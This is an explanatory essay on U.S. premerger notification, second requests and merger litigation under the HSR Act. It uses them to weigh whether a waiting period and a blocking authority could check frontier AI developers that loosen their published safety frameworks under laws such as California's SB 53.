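# Premerger waiting periods and the question of who could stop a weakened AI safety policy

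## Why mergers are notified in advance, and what it means to weaken an AI safety policy

Premerger notification rules require companies to tell the government about a merger before they carry it out. Congress adopted them for large U.S. deals in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act). The companies file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, then must observe a waiting period, which is usually 30 days but lasts several months if an agency examines the deal in depth. A waiting period is the time between notice of a planned step and the first day it can lawfully be taken.

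Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish policies on how they will manage severe risks, and they sometimes rewrite them. A waiting period like the one for mergers would give outsiders time to examine a weaker policy before it took effect. It is less clear that this time would be useful, because the agencies that review mergers can also demand documents and go to court.

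### Mergers before 1976

The HSR Act did not make any legal merger illegal. In *Merger Antitrust Law*, a course guide for Georgetown law students, Dale Collins (2026) calls the Act procedural. The test of legality remained Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The agencies could already sue under Section 7, but timing was a problem.

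Companies often closed a deal before either agency had a proper chance to study it. According to the agencies' own account in the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, consumers then bore the harm while the government fought a long lawsuit over the completed merger. Even when the government won, traditional principles of equity (the rules on when a court should order somebody to do something) often kept judges from breaking up the merged company, and the harm continued.

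A judge has reason to hesitate before ordering a buyer to sell off a business it has acquired (a divestiture order). Peter Rodino, the Act's principal sponsor in the House, compared separating merged companies to trying to "unscramble an omelet". By the time of a judgment, Collins explains, the buyer may have fired key employees, sold or shut facilities, ended research programs and merged the rest into its own operations. A divestiture order can cover only what is left of the acquired business.

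"Often" is vague, though, and the agencies using it here are describing a problem that their own program exists to fix. The economist Kenneth Elzinga had measured the problem several years before the Act, first in a doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (1967), and then in an article based on it, *The Antimerger Law* (1969).

The government had a strikingly good record of winning its merger cases, and Elzinga wanted to know what happened afterwards. He examined 39 cases under Section 7, as Congress had amended it in 1950, in which the merger had broken the law or the companies had settled. He went through docket files and compliance reports at the FTC and pleadings at the Antitrust Division to see what relief the government had obtained. His main criteria were whether the divested firm was independent and viable as a business.

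On that basis, Elzinga rated the relief successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. So 29 of the 39, or about three-quarters, fell into the bottom two categories. Those ratings ignore how long the relief took. When he also counted time, he rated more than three-quarters of the cases unsuccessful.

The reasons Elzinga found were mostly practical. Somebody had to rebuild the acquired firm, decide which parts to sell, and find a suitable buyer. The government often settled instead for orders about how the merged company marketed its goods, which he thought ineffective and expensive to enforce. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1947 line about a government that "has won a lawsuit and lost a cause".

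The 39 cases are limited evidence because Elzinga rated the conditions under which competition ought to return, rather than measuring prices or market shares before and after. A viable, independent firm might still compete weakly, and a market might recover through new entrants without a court's help. The ratings are also one man's judgment, and they cover only cases in which the government obtained relief, so they don't show how many harmful mergers went unchallenged. Still, 21 failures in 39 cases that the government had won or settled are hard to dismiss.

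### El Paso Natural Gas

The best-known of the long cases began in 1957. El Paso Natural Gas was then the only company piping gas into California from other states, and Pacific Northwest Pipeline had been trying to sell gas there too. By May, El Paso had bought nearly all of Pacific Northwest's stock, and in July the Justice Department sued. El Paso still applied to the Federal Power Commission, which then regulated gas pipelines, for permission to take over Pacific Northwest's assets. The commission gave permission in December 1959, and El Paso completed the merger on the last day of that year.

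In *United States v. El Paso Natural Gas Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court held the acquisition unlawful and directed the lower court to order divestiture "without delay". But El Paso kept the business until 1974, more than sixteen years after the government sued. In 1967 the Court had rejected a settlement between the government and El Paso and sent the case to a different judge.

This story only partly supports the lesson usually drawn from it, that the agencies needed advance notice. El Paso had already bought the stock when the government sued, so earlier notice would have helped there. But the two companies did not combine their assets for another 29 months, and throughout that time the Justice Department knew about the plan and had a lawsuit pending against it. Knowledge and time were not enough to keep the companies apart. The department lacked a preliminary injunction, a court order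 that forbids a step until the case about it is over.

Elzinga discussed both preliminary injunctions and a duty to notify mergers in advance as possible reforms, and his thesis treats notification as a way to make preliminary relief easier to get. On this view, notice was useful because it got the government to a judge before the companies merged. Officials at the FTC and the Justice Department now say that their ability to obtain timely and effective relief has improved significantly since the notification program began in 1978. They are probably right, but they are judging the combined effect of notice, waiting and the power to sue.

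### Safety frameworks and how they loosen

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, and OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, describes how the company will test for them, and sets out what it will do if a model has them.

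These documents began as voluntary promises, but for the largest companies they are now partly a legal duty. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Miles Kodama and Michael Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation group METR, sets out the rules. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must publish a framework on their websites. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties, and protects its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run the model. Catastrophic risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape the control of their developers or users.

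New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require more detailed frameworks. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice with a chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the underlying law.

Under the most relevant provision of SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The company therefore writes much of the rule that binds it, and rewording the framework can change what the law requires of the company.

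A loosening is a change to a safety framework that removes or weakens a commitment the developer had made. Suppose a company's framework says, "If our tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards in this policy are not in place, we will pause training." The company then changes "we will pause training" to "we will consider pausing training" and leaves the tests and safeguards as they were. Under the old wording, an outsider who learned the test results and saw that training had continued could say the company had broken its promise. Under the new wording, the company can consider a pause, decide against it and keep training without violating its policy, so there would be very little basis for a fine that might have been possible before.

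Most real revisions are more complicated than that. A company might raise the level of danger at which a promise applies, test less often, or hand a decision from a committee to the chief executive. It might also drop one promise and add two others. The dropped promise is a loosening under the definition above, whatever else the revision contains, so somebody has to compare the old and new texts promise by promise. It is easier to tell which mergers companies must notify, because that depends mainly on the deal's value and in some cases on the size of the parties.

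Calling a change a loosening also does not imply that the change is bad. A developer may drop a test because it never measured anything, and a sensible reviewer would approve that loosening. Similarly, the merger agencies let the great majority of notified deals go ahead without a closer look. A company that ignores its framework without changing the text has broken its promise rather than loosened its policy, and a waiting period for changes to the text would not cover that.

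### What a company can take back

The argument for reviewing mergers before they close is that later remedies work badly. The comparison holds only if something about a weakened AI safety policy is similarly hard to undo.

The policy text itself is easy to reverse. If the invented company regretted its new sentence, it could put the old one back the same afternoon. Undoing a merger is much harder, because it can require finding a buyer or rebuilding a factory.

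Restoring the policy might not undo what the company did in the meantime. Suppose it kept training for four months under the weaker sentence and produced a model that the old sentence would have delayed. If it then published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them would still have a copy after the policy was restored. If it offered the model only through its own servers, it could switch the model off. That wouldn't reverse what users had already done with it, but it would be a much cleaner remedy than most of Elzinga's cases allowed.

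The dangerous step may come at training, well before any release, because even if the company never releases the model, someone may steal the weights or the company may use it internally in risky ways. SB 53 already addresses both risks. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

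The order of events therefore plausibly matters for AI policies too. But this is an inference from how companies store and copy models, which is weaker evidence than Elzinga's files.

Mergers and policy changes also differ in when the harm happens. Two competitors become one on the day a merger closes, so a wait before closing comes immediately before the harm. A policy change only permits later acts. If the developer planned no large training run or release for the next six months, a reviewer could start work after the new text took effect and lose almost nothing. If it planned a release for the following week, each day of delay in starting the review would matter. This suggests that a wait might do more good if it applied to the training run or the release rather than the document, or that a wait on the document should at least also delay whatever the new wording would permit.

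### Power to act, or delay and publicity

Suppose the order of events does matter. It remains to ask what a waiting period contributes, and there are two rival answers.

One answer is that a waiting period works mainly when a blocking authority can act during it. A blocking authority is a person or body with the legal power to stop a step, or to have a court stop it, before it takes effect. Legal power alone is not quite enough. The merger agencies also meet five conditions: they get notice before the change, can demand information, have a standard to judge by, can obtain a remedy in time, and have the staff and the will to use all this. If this answer is right, a 30-day wait before a weaker safety framework took effect would mostly just give people time to read it.

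The rival claim is that delay and publicity alone provide much of the protection, even if no one can forbid a change. Collins lists delay among the costs of antitrust review and tells his students that it can be expensive even when the companies eventually close their deal. A developer facing a month's wait might not bother with a marginal change. Publicity could lead employees, customers, investors and legislators to put pressure on the company, because they would learn of the loosening while it could still drop the change without having to reverse itself.

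Merger statistics alone can't settle this. FTC figures for fiscal year 2025 cover eighteen deals against which the two agencies took action. The parties abandoned four of them before or without a lawsuit and restructured four more after the Antitrust Division raised concerns. Those eight outcomes seem to support the rival claim because no judge ordered them, but every one of the companies knew that the agency questioning it could sue, and the threat of a lawsuit can change a deal without a court order.

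In the cases from before 1976, the government had the power to sue and usually won, yet on Elzinga's ratings it mostly failed to repair the damage. The power to act late is therefore worth much less than the government's record in court suggests. To learn what time is worth without power, we need evidence from waiting periods in which nobody could stop the change. If companies and officials in those cases went ahead regardless, that would support the first claim. If they often withdrew or rewrote their plans, a wait before an AI developer's weaker policy took effect could be worth having even if nobody had the authority to block it.

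## The filing, the waiting period and the second request

Companies planning a large U.S. merger usually have to wait 30 days before closing. Before that period ends, an agency can start a second waiting period by demanding more documents, and its length depends mostly on how quickly the companies produce them. Few deals reach this second stage; about one in fifty did in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025).

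### Which deals companies have to report

The HSR Act applies when one company acquires another's voting shares or assets, and the main test is the value of what the buyer will hold afterwards. The FTC adjusts the threshold every year in line with gross national product. It raised the threshold to $126.4 million in February 2025, and Outlook Business' *KKR will pay $250 million to settle a US DOJ case* puts the current threshold at about $134 million.

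In 2025, the size of the companies also mattered for deals above the threshold but worth no more than $505.8 million, according to *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2025). Companies generally had to report such a deal only if one side had at least $252.9 million in sales or assets and the other had at least $25.3 million. Companies of any size had to report larger deals unless an exemption applied. One exemption covers an investor who holds no more than 10% of a company's voting shares and stays entirely passive. An investor who takes a board seat loses this exemption.

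A fixed dollar threshold is easy to apply, but companies can easily structure deals to fall just below it. In July 2024, when the reporting threshold was $119.5 million, the heart device maker Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical for $115 million plus milestone payments. Edwards also agreed to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The FTC alleged that the two transactions together were large enough to report, and that the companies deliberately split them because Edwards worried that a review would delay closing.

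A day after the purchase, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, the only other company with a comparable heart valve in U.S. clinical trials. The FTC found the unreported purchase while investigating the JenaValve deal, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Edwards and Genesis denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $12 million. A court entered the judgment on November 3, 2026, as National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reports.

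We can't tell from the Edwards case how much trouble the company would have taken to avoid a month's wait in which nobody could intervene. If the FTC's account is right, Edwards went to some trouble to avoid a delay, which suggests that delay is a burden in itself. But the delay it allegedly feared came with an investigation, and a judge later blocked its purchase of JenaValve.

Some deals fall outside the Act because they don't look like acquisitions. National Law Review cites "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up, and licensing agreements and alliances, especially in AI. An exclusive license counts as an asset, however, so it can still be covered. The agencies have asked for public comments on changes to the notification form that would cover acqui-hires and similar arrangements, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal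 of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026).

A waiting period for AI safety policies would have a similar gap if a developer could leave the published text unchanged but relax its internal guidance on how staff apply it.

### What goes into the filing

In most deals, the buyer and the seller separately file data about the transaction, the industry and their own businesses. They must also submit what lawyers call "Item 4" documents, papers about the deal that discuss markets, market shares, competition or synergies (the savings and other gains the companies expect from combining).

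These papers are probably the most revealing part of the filing. A board deciding whether to spend a billion dollars wants to know who the competitors are and whether prices will go up. Its advisers have to give it useful answers, although they know that antitrust lawyers may read their slides later.

The companies must supply the right documents and certify that the filing is accurate, as the Justice Department stressed in a complaint about false filings by the private equity firm KKR. They do not have to define the market, calculate their share of it or argue that the deal is legal. The agency staff have to work that out.

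Missing information can keep the waiting period from starting. If the FTC notices a gap when the filing arrives, it can "bounce" the filing, and the waiting period begins only when the companies have fixed it. If the companies left out required business documents and nobody noticed, the filing was still ineffective and the waiting period never began. Collins says the agencies usually discover the omission months later, among the papers from a second request, and that they have made companies file again and repeat the entire process.

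### The first 30 days

Suppose two companies file complete forms on Monday, March 1, 2027. Under the FTC's guidance on timing, the next day is day one, so the 30-day waiting period ends at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on March 31. The period is 15 days for a sale out of bankruptcy or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to the target's shareholders, so it would end on March 16.

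The FTC's Premerger Notification Office checks only that the form is technically in order. Lawyers at both agencies review the deal itself, and if either agency wants to investigate, the two must agree on which of them will. They call this "clearance", meaning that one agency has cleared the other to investigate, not that the deal has been approved.

An agency gets the case if it is the only one interested. If both are interested, they negotiate, considering which has more experience with the industry or the companies and which got the last disputed case. The companies' 30-day waiting period keeps running while they negotiate, and in extreme cases, Collins writes, these "clearance battles" go on until its last day. Attempts to divide up the industries in advance have failed because neither the agencies nor the congressional committees that oversee them want to give up jurisdiction.

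The investigating staff usually first call the companies 7 to 10 days after the filing, when up to a third of the waiting period has passed. They ask for business plans, market research from the last three years and contact details for the largest customers. The companies don't have to answer at this stage, though they usually have good reason to cooperate. The staff then spend most of the remaining time phoning customers and competitors. They give customers' views a lot of weight, on the theory that a sophisticated buyer knows whether a merger will hurt it.

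If neither agency has made a second request by the end of March 31, the companies can close on April 1 without a letter or any other action from the agencies. An agency can also end the wait early if the companies ask.

The companies can therefore close the deal if the agency does nothing before the waiting period ends, whether it studied the deal and found nothing wrong, lost three weeks to a clearance dispute, or was short of staff. In a licensing system, by contrast, an applicant has to wait for approval.

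The end of the waiting period isn't approval. Collins tells his students that a deal gains no immunity by getting through HSR review, and either agency can still challenge it years later. By then the agency would again face the problem of breaking up a merged company. If the companies don't close the deal within a year of the end of the waiting period, they have to file and wait again.

Only the buyer can get more time without a second request, by withdrawing its filing before the 30 days are up and refiling within two business days. This starts a new waiting period. In the example, the buyer might withdraw on March 31 and refile on Friday, April 2. The new period would run to Monday, May 3, because the thirtieth day is a Sunday. The buyer can do this without paying another fee only once, and only if the deal has not changed in any important way. In 2025, the fee ranged from $30,000 to $2.39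 million.

A buyer in a hurry to close would be unlikely to volunteer for another month of waiting if the agency could not otherwise issue a second request, which can take most of a year. Much of the cooperation in merger review seems to work this way, with companies accepting a small delay because an agency could impose a much larger one.

### The second request

A second request is an agency's demand for more documents and data, and it pauses the waiting period. The agency can issue only one, and must do so before the first waiting period expires.

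The companies then collect and review documents, write answers to detailed questions and send employees to testify. They also negotiate with the staff over how much they have to produce. Collins estimates that this takes 8 to 38 weeks. The process ends with substantial compliance, when both companies have answered fully enough to start the final statutory wait.

That final wait is 30 days. For cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales it is 10 days, and it starts when the buyer has complied, whether or not the target has. If the companies in the example received a second request on March 31 and both certified compliance on August 31, they could close on October 1 unless the agency had obtained a court order against the deal. If they never complied, their filing would lapse 18 months after they made it.

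The companies certify their own compliance, so the agencies have to guard against false claims. In November 2024 the Antitrust Division accused the home health provider Amedisys of falsely certifying that it had answered fully and truthfully. Amedisys later agreed to a $1.1 million penalty in a wider settlement over its sale to UnitedHealth.

After a second request, the final 30 days can't begin until the reviewer has the documents, so the companies control how long the wait lasts and have a reason to answer quickly. If the wait ended on a fixed date, they would have a reason to answer slowly and hope the reviewer ran out of time. This is the most useful feature of the design and probably the first that a waiting period for AI policies should copy, but it requires a law that gives somebody the power to pause the waiting period.

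The agency has an incentive to make its second request broad, because a broader request takes longer to answer and gives the agency more time to think without having to justify the delay to anyone. Collins says second requests became significantly broader under the Biden administration and took much longer to satisfy.

He also reproduces figures from the law firm Dechert on how long significant investigations lasted, counted from the deal's announcement. The average was 7.1 months in 2011 and 2012 and 11.4 months from 2021 to 2024. These figures leave out second requests that ended without a public statement, so they describe the harder cases. They include extra time that companies agreed by contract to give the agencies beyond the statutory wait.

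In July 2026 the Justice Department announced a new approach intended to shorten the process. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) describes how companies in some cases first produce a smaller set of priority documents, which the staff read before deciding whether to close the investigation, narrow the request or insist on the full production. In August the department closed its investigation of a merger between two software companies, Seismic and Highspot, after a three-month second request. One quick case doesn't show that the new approach works, but it makes sense to ask first for the documents that could settle the question.

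### How many deals get that far

The FTC's annual report gives the numbers for each stage in fiscal 2025.

| Stage | FTC | Justice Department | Total | Share of 1,944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals reported | | | 2,006 | |
| Deals in which a second request was possible | | | 1,944 | 100% |
| Deals cleared to one agency for investigation | 97 | 92 | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second requests | 20 | 21 | 41 | 2.1% |
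| Enforcement actions | 8 | 10 | 18 | not comparable |

The second row has 62 fewer deals than the first, mostly because of technicalities such as incomplete filings, certain exempt transactions and deals that the companies withdrew before the waiting period began.

Dividing the 18 enforcement actions by the 41 second requests does not give the share of second requests that lead to enforcement. Two of the actions concerned deals that nobody had reported under the Act, so no second request was possible. The agencies also count an action in the year they first made it public, even if the companies filed in an earlier year. For example, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve in July 2024, in fiscal 2024, but the FTC sued in August 2025, near the end of fiscal 2025.

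The first four rows are safer to compare. In about 90% of the deals an agency could have examined, neither agency opened even a preliminary investigation. In about 98%, the agencies made no second request, so the companies only had to wait through the first stage, or less if the agencies ended it early.

Second requests are much more common for very large deals. Of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, the agencies investigated ten and issued second requests in four. They issued none in the 195 deals worth between $200 million and $300 million.

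The agencies' capacity may also affect how likely a deal is to get a second request. In fiscal 2020 companies reported 1,637 deals and the agencies issued 48 second requests. The next year reported deals more than doubled to 3,520, but second requests rose only to 66, so their share fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. In 2022 it fell to 1.6%.

A simple explanation is that the agencies did not have twice as many lawyers, though the extra deals may instead have been unusually harmless. The totals can't show which explanation is right, but a reviewer with a fixed staff and deadline will tend to look less closely when filings increase.

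The agencies' leadership also changes. *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*, by Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, compares fiscal 2025 with fiscal 2024. Second requests fell from 59 to 41 and enforcement actions from 32 to 18, although the number of reported deals barely changed and the statutory timetable stayed the same. The drop may partly reflect different deals, but the change in leadership in January 2025 is another obvious possible cause.

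### What happens to companies that don't wait

A company that breaks the filing or waiting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each day of the violation, or about $19.4 million for a full year. The agencies set that maximum in January 2025, and the law firm Akerman still listed it as current in September 2026.

The agencies generally don't seek a penalty the first time a company fails to file by mistake, provided it files promptly once it notices and has a reasonable explanation. In fiscal 2025 they received 31 of these late filings and brought three lawsuits for penalties. They learn of violations from the business press and from tips by competitors, customers and suppliers.

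Companies that file properly can also break the rules by combining their operations before the waiting period ends. Lawyers call this gun jumping. In one of the three lawsuits, the FTC alleged that the oil company EP Energy let its buyer, Verdun, and an affiliated company, XCL, take control of important parts of its daily operations before the $1.4 billion sale closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, and the court entered the judgment in February 2026.

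The rule against gun jumping is essential, because a waiting period achieves little if the buyer is already running the business. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent of gun jumping if it started a training run that only the new policy allows while the old one was still supposed to be in force.

The case against KKR concerned the honesty of the filings themselves. The Justice Department sued in January 2025, alleging violations in at least 16 deals during 2021 and 2022. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) breaks the allegations down: KKR altered documents in eight deals, left out required ones in ten, and failed to file at all in two. (Some deals fall into more than one group.)

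Another law firm, Wachtell Lipton, quotes the department as saying that the altered and missing papers would have helped "illuminate the competitive impact of a transaction". KKR denied the claims.

The annual report describes this case as pending, with a maximum penalty above $650 million. On August 26, 2026, the two sides proposed a settlement of $250 million, more than twenty times any previous HSR penalty. The court still has to accept it. In December, the court asked for more details after KKR said that the penalty would have no financial impact on it (Perlman, 2026, *Judge Needs More Info On DOJ's $250M HSR Deal With KKR*). The likely reason for the lack of impact is that outside law firms are reimbursing the money, as Outlook Business reported, citing Bloomberg.

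It is hard to say whether these penalties deter anybody. XCL, Verdun and EP Energy paid about 0.4% of the value of their deal, which a buyer could treat as a cost of doing business. Penalties in the earlier cases Collins lists ranged from under 1% of the legal maximum to all of it. The threat of having to refile and restart the wait may well worry companies more, since it puts the deal itself at risk.

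Even so, an HSR violator could owe $1 million after 19 days, which is SB 53's maximum penalty per violation.

### The dispute over the form

The program used much the same form for most of its history. In October 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted unanimously to expand the form, and the new version took effect on February 10, 2025. Steptoe's *Update On New HSR Rule* (2025) lists the main additions. Companies had to explain in writing why they wanted the deal and where their products or supply chains overlapped. They also had to name their top customers and key officers, give more detail on minority investors, and submit more of their ordinary business documents.

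Companies appear to have hurried to file before the new form replaced the old one. They reported 213 deals in February 2025 and 75 in March, compared with 139 and 123 in the same months of 2024. Other events may have slowed dealmaking in March 2025, however.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, had sued in January 2025. The HSR Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal might be illegal. The Chamber argued that this wording barred the agency from imposing large costs on every filer for information that would seldom help it decide whether to issue a second request. Steptoe notes that before 2025 the agencies got this sort of material only from companies whose deals worried them, through voluntary requests or second requests.

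On February 12, 2026, a federal judge in Texas agreed with the Chamber and struck down the entire form. Milbank's *HSR "Re-Form"* (2026) explains that he found the FTC had exceeded its authority because it had not shown that the benefits justified the costs, and that its rulemaking was "arbitrary and capricious". According to a summary on Mondaq, the court also observed that the FTC could not connect the old form's alleged failings to any failure to catch illegal mergers, and that the agency investigates only about 8% of reported deals, so the other 92% of filers would bear higher costs without any benefit.

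The FTC appealed and, as MLex reported, told the appeals court that without the new form the agencies would "lack critical information during their initial premerger review". The court let the new form remain in use for a few weeks, but on March 19 it refused a longer stay, and the agencies went back to the old form the same day.

In May the court put the appeal on hold until December 31, 2026, to give the agencies time to write a replacement rule. The agencies expected to have it by the end of the year, but in November National Law Review was still telling companies to keep using the old form and watch for a proposal.

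The court's point about the 92% is weaker than it looks, because the agencies need the information before they know which 8% to investigate. As with any screening test, most results will be negative, and the cost of getting them isn't wasted if that is how the agencies find the rest.

The missing evidence about illegal mergers is a more serious problem for the FTC. After more than forty years with the old form, it should have been able to identify some harmful deals that got through because the form required too little information. Such deals are hard to find, since an agency that never investigated a merger may never learn its effects. But the FTC was asking thousands of companies to do more work, and it needed stronger support than the plausible claim that more information helps.

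According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* (2026), agency staff can still request the material covered by the new form, either in a voluntary request letter during the first 30 days or in a second request. The agencies can therefore manage without the form. A thin filing delays them at the start, but they can often recover that time by pausing the waiting period.

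Somebody reviewing a change to an AI safety policy might not be able to make a second request, and would then have to rely on the first notice and whatever the developer volunteers. At a minimum, the notice would need to include the old and new wording of every changed commitment, the company's internal analysis of why it wanted the change, and the relevant test results. It would also need to list any training run or release that the new wording would permit in the coming months.

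That would be a lot to ask of two thousand companies a year. But only a few developers train frontier models, and they don't rewrite their safety frameworks often, so the Chamber's complaint about burdening many harmless filers would be much weaker.

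## The power to sue, and the timing agreements that rest on it

A second request can hold up a merger for most of a year, but it can't stop one. The companies can close the deal thirty days after they have answered the request, unless a federal judge has ordered them to wait. Companies give up a lot to avoid a lawsuit or improve their chances in one, including agreeing to wait weeks longer than the HSR Act requires.

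### Who has to persuade a judge

Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department can block a pending merger on its own. Collins (2026), in *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*, contrasts them with the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which can. Under EU law, companies may not close a notified deal until the Commission clears it. If the Commission prohibits the deal, the companies have to ask a court to overturn the decision and can't close in the meantime.

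If the Commission misses its legal deadlines, the deal counts as cleared. So in both systems, a deal eventually goes through if the authority does nothing. But the Commission can act on serious doubts itself, while an American agency with the same doubts needs evidence that will convince a judge.

Lawmakers would face the same choice in regulating AI safety policies. They could require a developer to get approval for a weaker policy, so the developer would have to make the case for the change, or they could require the reviewer to sue to stop it. A reviewer who had to sue would need to make the case against the change, usually while knowing much less about the models than the developer.

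### What the agencies have to show

The Justice Department and the FTC sue under different laws (Collins, 2026, *Merger Antitrust Litigation*). The Justice Department relies on Section 15 of the Clayton Act, which directs government lawyers to bring suits to "prevent and restrain" antitrust violations. The FTC relies on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek preliminary injunctions and, "in proper cases", permanent ones.

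Both agencies have to connect their case to Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars mergers that "may" substantially lessen competition. Because the judge is predicting what the merged company will do, the agency doesn't have to show that prices have already gone up. It does have to define the market and show that harm to competition there is reasonably probable.

To get a preliminary injunction, the Justice Department has to meet the same test as most litigants. It must show that it is likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships favors the order, and that the order would serve the public interest. Judges often combine the injunction hearing with the full trial, in which case the department has to prove its whole case.

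The FTC's test is easier to meet, at least on paper. According to WilmerHale's *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026), the judge weighs the equities (roughly, what each side and the public stand to lose) together with the FTC's chances of eventually winning. The FTC can generally satisfy this by raising questions about the merger "so serious, substantial, difficult and doubtful" that they deserve a full investigation. According to the law firm Weil, the FTC has argued that a judge can stop a merger on this basis without necessarily deciding whether it is illegal.

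It isn't clear how much easier the test is in practice. As WilmerHale points out, a judge looks at the market and the likely effects on competition under either test, and lawyers have long debated whether the FTC gets more lenient treatment.

Until recently, the FTC was supposed to challenge a deal in two steps. It would ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction to pause the deal, then try the case before its own administrative judge, with the commissioners making the final decision. The second step seldom happened. The side that lost in federal court usually gave up or appealed, so the preliminary ruling decided whether the deal went through.

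The FTC has now dropped the second step. In December 2025 it asked a federal court in New York to permanently forbid the German manufacturer Henkel, which makes Loctite construction adhesives, from buying the rival brand Liquid Nails, and it didn't start an administrative case. In February 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency would generally handle merger challenges this way. The FTC reported that the judge blocked the $725 million deal on August 14, after a seven-day trial.

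The FTC didn't need a preliminary injunction against Henkel because the companies had agreed not to close until the eighth day after a judgment in their favor. But it had to prove that the merger would violate Section 7, as the Justice Department must, and follow the federal rules of evidence, which usually exclude hearsay. Under the old two-step process, the FTC had often persuaded judges to accept looser rules. A later chairman could go back to that process, since Congress hasn't changed the statute.

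The difference between these legal standards would matter a great deal for AI policies. Before a model's release, a reviewer might have a few worrying test results but no proof that anyone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Those results could be enough to raise a serious question, but probably not to win a trial.

### How the fiscal 2025 cases ended

The heart-valve case is the clearest example of the system working as Congress intended. The FTC sued in August 2025 to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve for $945 million. After a multi-day hearing, the judge issued a preliminary injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. Because they had not yet merged, nobody had to separate their research programs.

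The FTC also sued in March 2025 to stop the private equity firm GTCR from buying Surmodics. GTCR already owned Biocoat, and the FTC alleged that Biocoat and Surmodics were the two largest makers of certain coatings for medical devices. The court ruled against the agency, but the lawsuit had prompted the companies to sell part of Biocoat's coatings business, which the FTC says restored "some measure of competition".

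The agency is assessing its own work here, but it is hard to see why GTCR would have sold part of the business at that moment without a lawsuit. The FTC got this concession through the prospect of winning in court, so a count of its court victories would not include it.

Edwards and GTCR were two of the five cases in fiscal 2025 that the agencies took to court without first reaching a settlement. The Justice Department later settled two others. UnitedHealth agreed to sell at least 164 home health and hospice locations in order to buy Amedisys, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to sell a business and license some software in order to buy Juniper Networks. The fifth, the FTC's case against an agreement between Zillow and Redfin over rental advertising, was still awaiting trial when the agencies published their annual report.

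Of 18 enforcement actions, only the one against Edwards had ended with a judge forbidding the deal. In five more, the agencies announced a settlement without first going to court. The FTC, for example, let Alimentation Couche-Tard buy a chain of gas stations on the condition that it sell 35 of them. In the other eight, companies dropped or restructured their deals after an agency raised concerns.

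The agencies say they try to count an abandoned deal only if their investigation had found competition problems. Their counts may also miss some abandoned deals. The law firm Akin Gump, which tracks second requests through company disclosures as well as agency statements, found at least two deals in 2025 that the parties abandoned, citing trouble with second requests, although neither agency announced anything.

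Those two deals could support the idea that delay is a large part of what stops mergers. A buyer may run out of patience or financing before anyone has decided whether the merger is legal. But a company that publicly blames a long investigation may privately have expected to lose in court.

Cases that companies fought to a ruling offer a slightly better test. Collins gives the dates for three that the FTC brought in 2024.

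| Deal | FTC's complaint | Ruling on the injunction | Months in court | What the companies did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapestry and Capri | April 23, 2024 | Granted October 24, 2024 | 6.0 | Abandoned the deal |
| Tempur Sealy and Mattress Firm | July 2, 2024 | Denied January 31, 2025 | 7.0 | Closed the deal |
| Kroger and Albertsons | February 26, 2024 | Granted December 10, 2024 | 9.5 | Abandoned the deal |

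All three pairs of companies went through at least six months of litigation after the investigation. The companies that won closed their deal, and those that lost abandoned theirs. In these cases, the ruling seems to have mattered much more than the wait.

Three cases are a very small sample, and they aren't typical. Companies that can't withstand a long delay are likely to settle or walk away before a judge rules, so those that stay in court tend to be the ones that can. The table shows that a deal can still go through after a long delay, but it can't show how many deals companies abandoned earlier because of one.

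### Who else can sue

The federal agencies bring almost all merger cases because they have advance notice of deals, the documents and the money. For fiscal 2027, the Antitrust Division has asked Congress for about $245 million and 776 positions, 434 of them for attorneys. The FTC has asked for about $68 million and the equivalent of 250 full-time staff for merger enforcement. Merger filing fees should bring in about $573 million that year, split equally between the two agencies. Each agency's share is more than it has requested for all its competition work, but it can spend only what Congress authorizes.

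State attorneys general can also sue under Section 7 in federal court to stop a merger. They can often demand documents before suing, but they have smaller budgets and usually join a federal case instead of starting their own.

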